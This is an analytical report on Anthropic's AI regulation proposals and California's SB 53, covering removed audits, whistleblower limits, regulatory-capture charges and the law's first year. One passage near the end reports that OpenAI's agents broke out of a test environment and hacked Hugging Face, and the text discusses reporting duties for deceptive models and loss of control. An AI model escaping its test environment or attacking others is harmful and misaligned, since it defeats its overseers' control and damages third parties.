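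In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table compares the three sets of proposals.

| | July 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None | An independent evaluator reviews the company's risk report and publishes its findings | Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators embedded in companies |
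| Incident reports | None | To a government agency within 15 days | Disclosure of serious incidents |
| Models used only internally | Not mentioned | In six-monthly risk reports, if substantially riskier than released models | Risk assessment at the start of training and of internal use |
| Government power to block | None | Deployment of dangerous models | Release, internal use and training |
| State laws | Not mentioned | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal law, and only on the same subjects | States free to go further in most areas |

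The 2026 plans deal with most of the gaps in the first proposal. In the June version, the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also anticipated that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The November outline also includes a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. It could be a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei also wanted legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

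Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quoted Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argued that a single careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved well. That risk already existed in July 2025, when Anthropic proposed a law that a careless company could comply with by accurately disclosing its careless practices.

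Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

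Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats, who have promised to make AI a priority, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed, and that Republicans were unlikely to provide enough votes to override a veto.

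## The endorsement of California's SB 53 and what the law made binding

Congress had not acted on Anthropic's July proposal when California passed a similar law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025).

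SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. Developers would have needed safeguards against catastrophic harm, a way to shut a model down and an outside auditor, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted copies of developers' safety records.

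In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only with major changes. It preferred to make companies liable if a catastrophe happened and their precautions had been poor, rather than have the state enforce safety measures before any harm had occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of Anthropic's requests. On 21 August its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

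Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 the group recommended combining disclosure by developers with outside evaluation, an approach it called "trust but verify". It cited the example of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

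### Anthropic's reasons and requests

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It repeated its July argument that without a legal duty, developers might disclose less, and added that such a duty would hold competitors to the same standard. It also approved of the bill's reliance on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Complying would take Anthropic little extra work because, as the company pointed out, it already did most of what the bill required.

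Anthropic asked for three improvements to SB 53. It warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

Legislators had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on two of these points. The July version would have required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and disclose how much access outside testers had and what restrictions they worked under. The final text requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The July version would also have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, whereas the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend such changes to the legislature.

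Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore independent audits, which they had also removed.

### What happened to the audits

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to the bill on 16 July 2025. From 2030, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each large developer was following its own safety protocol. In its July analysis, the committee wrote that the late start was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

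The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* dates its removal to the last week of August. This fits the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which shows that a committee approved amendments on 29 August. The Assembly committee's analysis of the 5 September version lists the audits among the deletions. Anthropic therefore endorsed the bill at least three days, and probably ten, after the audits were removed.

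It isn't clear who wanted the audit requirements removed. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. Wiener's office would not say who was responsible for individual edits. Nothing public shows that Anthropic asked for the deletion, though its own July proposal did not include audits either.

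Anthropic wrote that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. Outsiders can read what a company claims, but someone still has to check whether it is true. Transformer judged the amended bill more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years, but the San Francisco Public Press pointed out that the law gives officials no power to review the redactions.

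### The proposal and the law compared

The table compares Anthropic's July 2025 proposal with the final text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The largest developers, for example those with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
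| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; misaligned autonomy | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or other serious crimes by a model, or loss of control |
| Published framework | Required, with seven minimum standards | Required, covering ten topics; yearly review, and reasons for material changes |
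| Reports at deployment | System card | Transparency report, which can be part of a system card |
| Incident reports | None | To the state within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Models used internally | Not mentioned | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Whistleblowers | Lying about compliance becomes illegal, so that existing protections can apply | Ban on retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal reporting channel |
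| Penalties | Civil penalties of unspecified size, after 30 days to correct a violation | Up to $1 million per violation, with no correction period |
| Independent audits | None | None |

SB 53 went further than Anthropic's proposal in several ways. It added incident reports and the summaries on internal models, and it does not guarantee a developer that breaks its own framework a chance to fix the violation before being fined. It also covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic had left out, but only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That part of the definition would not cover a criminal directing a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. The July version of the bill had included models that "assist in a cyberattack".

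The law is weaker than the proposal in other respects. Its revenue threshold is five times as high, and it doesn't require companies to certify that they are following their frameworks. It does prohibit large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Like the proposal, the law sets no minimum level of safety. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, developers must disclose "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The previous section's company, which asked its model twenty questions about pathogens, could probably comply with SB 53 too, provided it addressed all ten topics and did what it said it would.

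### The case for a stronger law

Critics who wanted a stronger SB 53 focused on what the late amendments had removed. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $7 billion, so the largest fine for one violation would have equaled about 75 minutes of its revenue. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to humanity's survival, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine was better than none, because without one companies would have no reason to comply.

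The amendments also narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, which Winshell (2025) criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost their protection, including the outside testers who might be best placed to notice that a published result was wrong. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower statute. An engineer who discovers that the company has lied about its framework therefore has some protection, but an engineer who sees something dangerous that breaks no law has less.

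Outsiders also can't read much of the new information. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and the summaries on internal models are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only anonymised annual totals of incidents and whistleblower reports, starting in 2027. Secrecy about an unpatched vulnerability is reasonable, but the public won't be able to learn from totals whether a particular company's safeguards failed.

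Supporters replied that the law was a first step. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, saw transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy", as Anthropic had in July. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasted the law with the European Union's approach, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. California's public disclosures contain less detail, but anyone can read them. Journalists and researchers can compare companies' promises with one another and with what the companies later do, though the disclosures help much less when the relevant facts are known only inside the company.

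### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Most of the organised opposition came from business. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Association opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, those three groups objected to $1 million fines for what might be only paperwork errors and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, twice what Anthropic had proposed. They also argued that a revenue threshold made little sense because a small company could build a dangerous model, a concern Newsom's working group shared.

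In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. At the September hearing, a Republican legislator asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill. Wiener answered that he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

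The best-known attack came on 14 October 2025, after the bill had become law, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of where AI was heading.

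Amodei answered in a public statement on 21 October. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had always preferred a single federal standard.

The law's text largely supports Amodei on start-ups. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but the clause on fines for breaking these rules names only large developers. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that met both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Rules for these five seem unlikely to protect Anthropic from small competitors.

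People who wanted a stricter law could make a better argument about regulatory capture. Anthropic helped draft the bill, endorsed it once the audits were gone, and got credit for supporting regulation that required little it wasn't already doing. Its requests for more detailed disclosure and updatable rules count against this reading, as does its call for mandatory outside evaluation in 2026. Still, the final bill suited Anthropic's interests well. Such suspicions are harder to dispel when staff move between companies and policy organisations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists its co-author Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, as now working at Anthropic. Another co-author has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

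### Two frameworks at Anthropic

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework under the new law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by how dangerous their capabilities are, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

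Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate, voluntary document, which it said would set out what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. California can fine the company for failing to follow the compliance framework, but not the RSP. The law's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk might cover a lie about the RSP, but it would not cover an open decision to break or rewrite it.

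Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and replaced some firm commitments with public goals on which Anthropic would grade its own progress. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, the world might end up less safe.

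In the revision, Anthropic also added a promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining the dangers its models posed and how well its safeguards dealt with them. In some circumstances, outside experts would see a report with few or no redactions and publish their own review. This outside review comes closer to independent verification than anything in SB 53.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. When Anthropic dropped these commitments, it announced the revision and gave its reasons, but the law would not have required it to, because the commitments were in the RSP rather than the compliance framework. If they had been in the framework, Anthropic could still have withdrawn them by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change.

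When legislators added the audits in July 2025, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. A law like this gives a company good reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Few company lawyers, for example, would want to make a commitment to stop training a valuable model enforceable. Developers may be more willing to experiment with demanding safeguards if they can't be fined for falling short, but the public then has a legal guarantee only for the less ambitious promises.

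### The law's first year

Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed the missing White House commitments, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. SB 53 contains no safety standard that could settle the matter, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised in its framework.

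That summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the final law, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. They must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 draft would have required them to report a loss of control even if it only damaged property or cost somebody money.

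The three incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026 would probably also have fallen below the threshold, so the public learned about them only because the company chose to publish them. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been mistaken to prefer the narrower law to SB 1047.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws" in general, so SB 53 may not be the basis for the investigation. Still, the subpoena shows that the state can demand information from a developer after something has visibly gone wrong. No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early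 December 2026.

Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. New York and Illinois have since followed California with their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers defended California's approach as a way to gather evidence but concluded that the state would need stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none has become law. Bonta has joined a state senator in introducing a California bill to slow AI development and strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).
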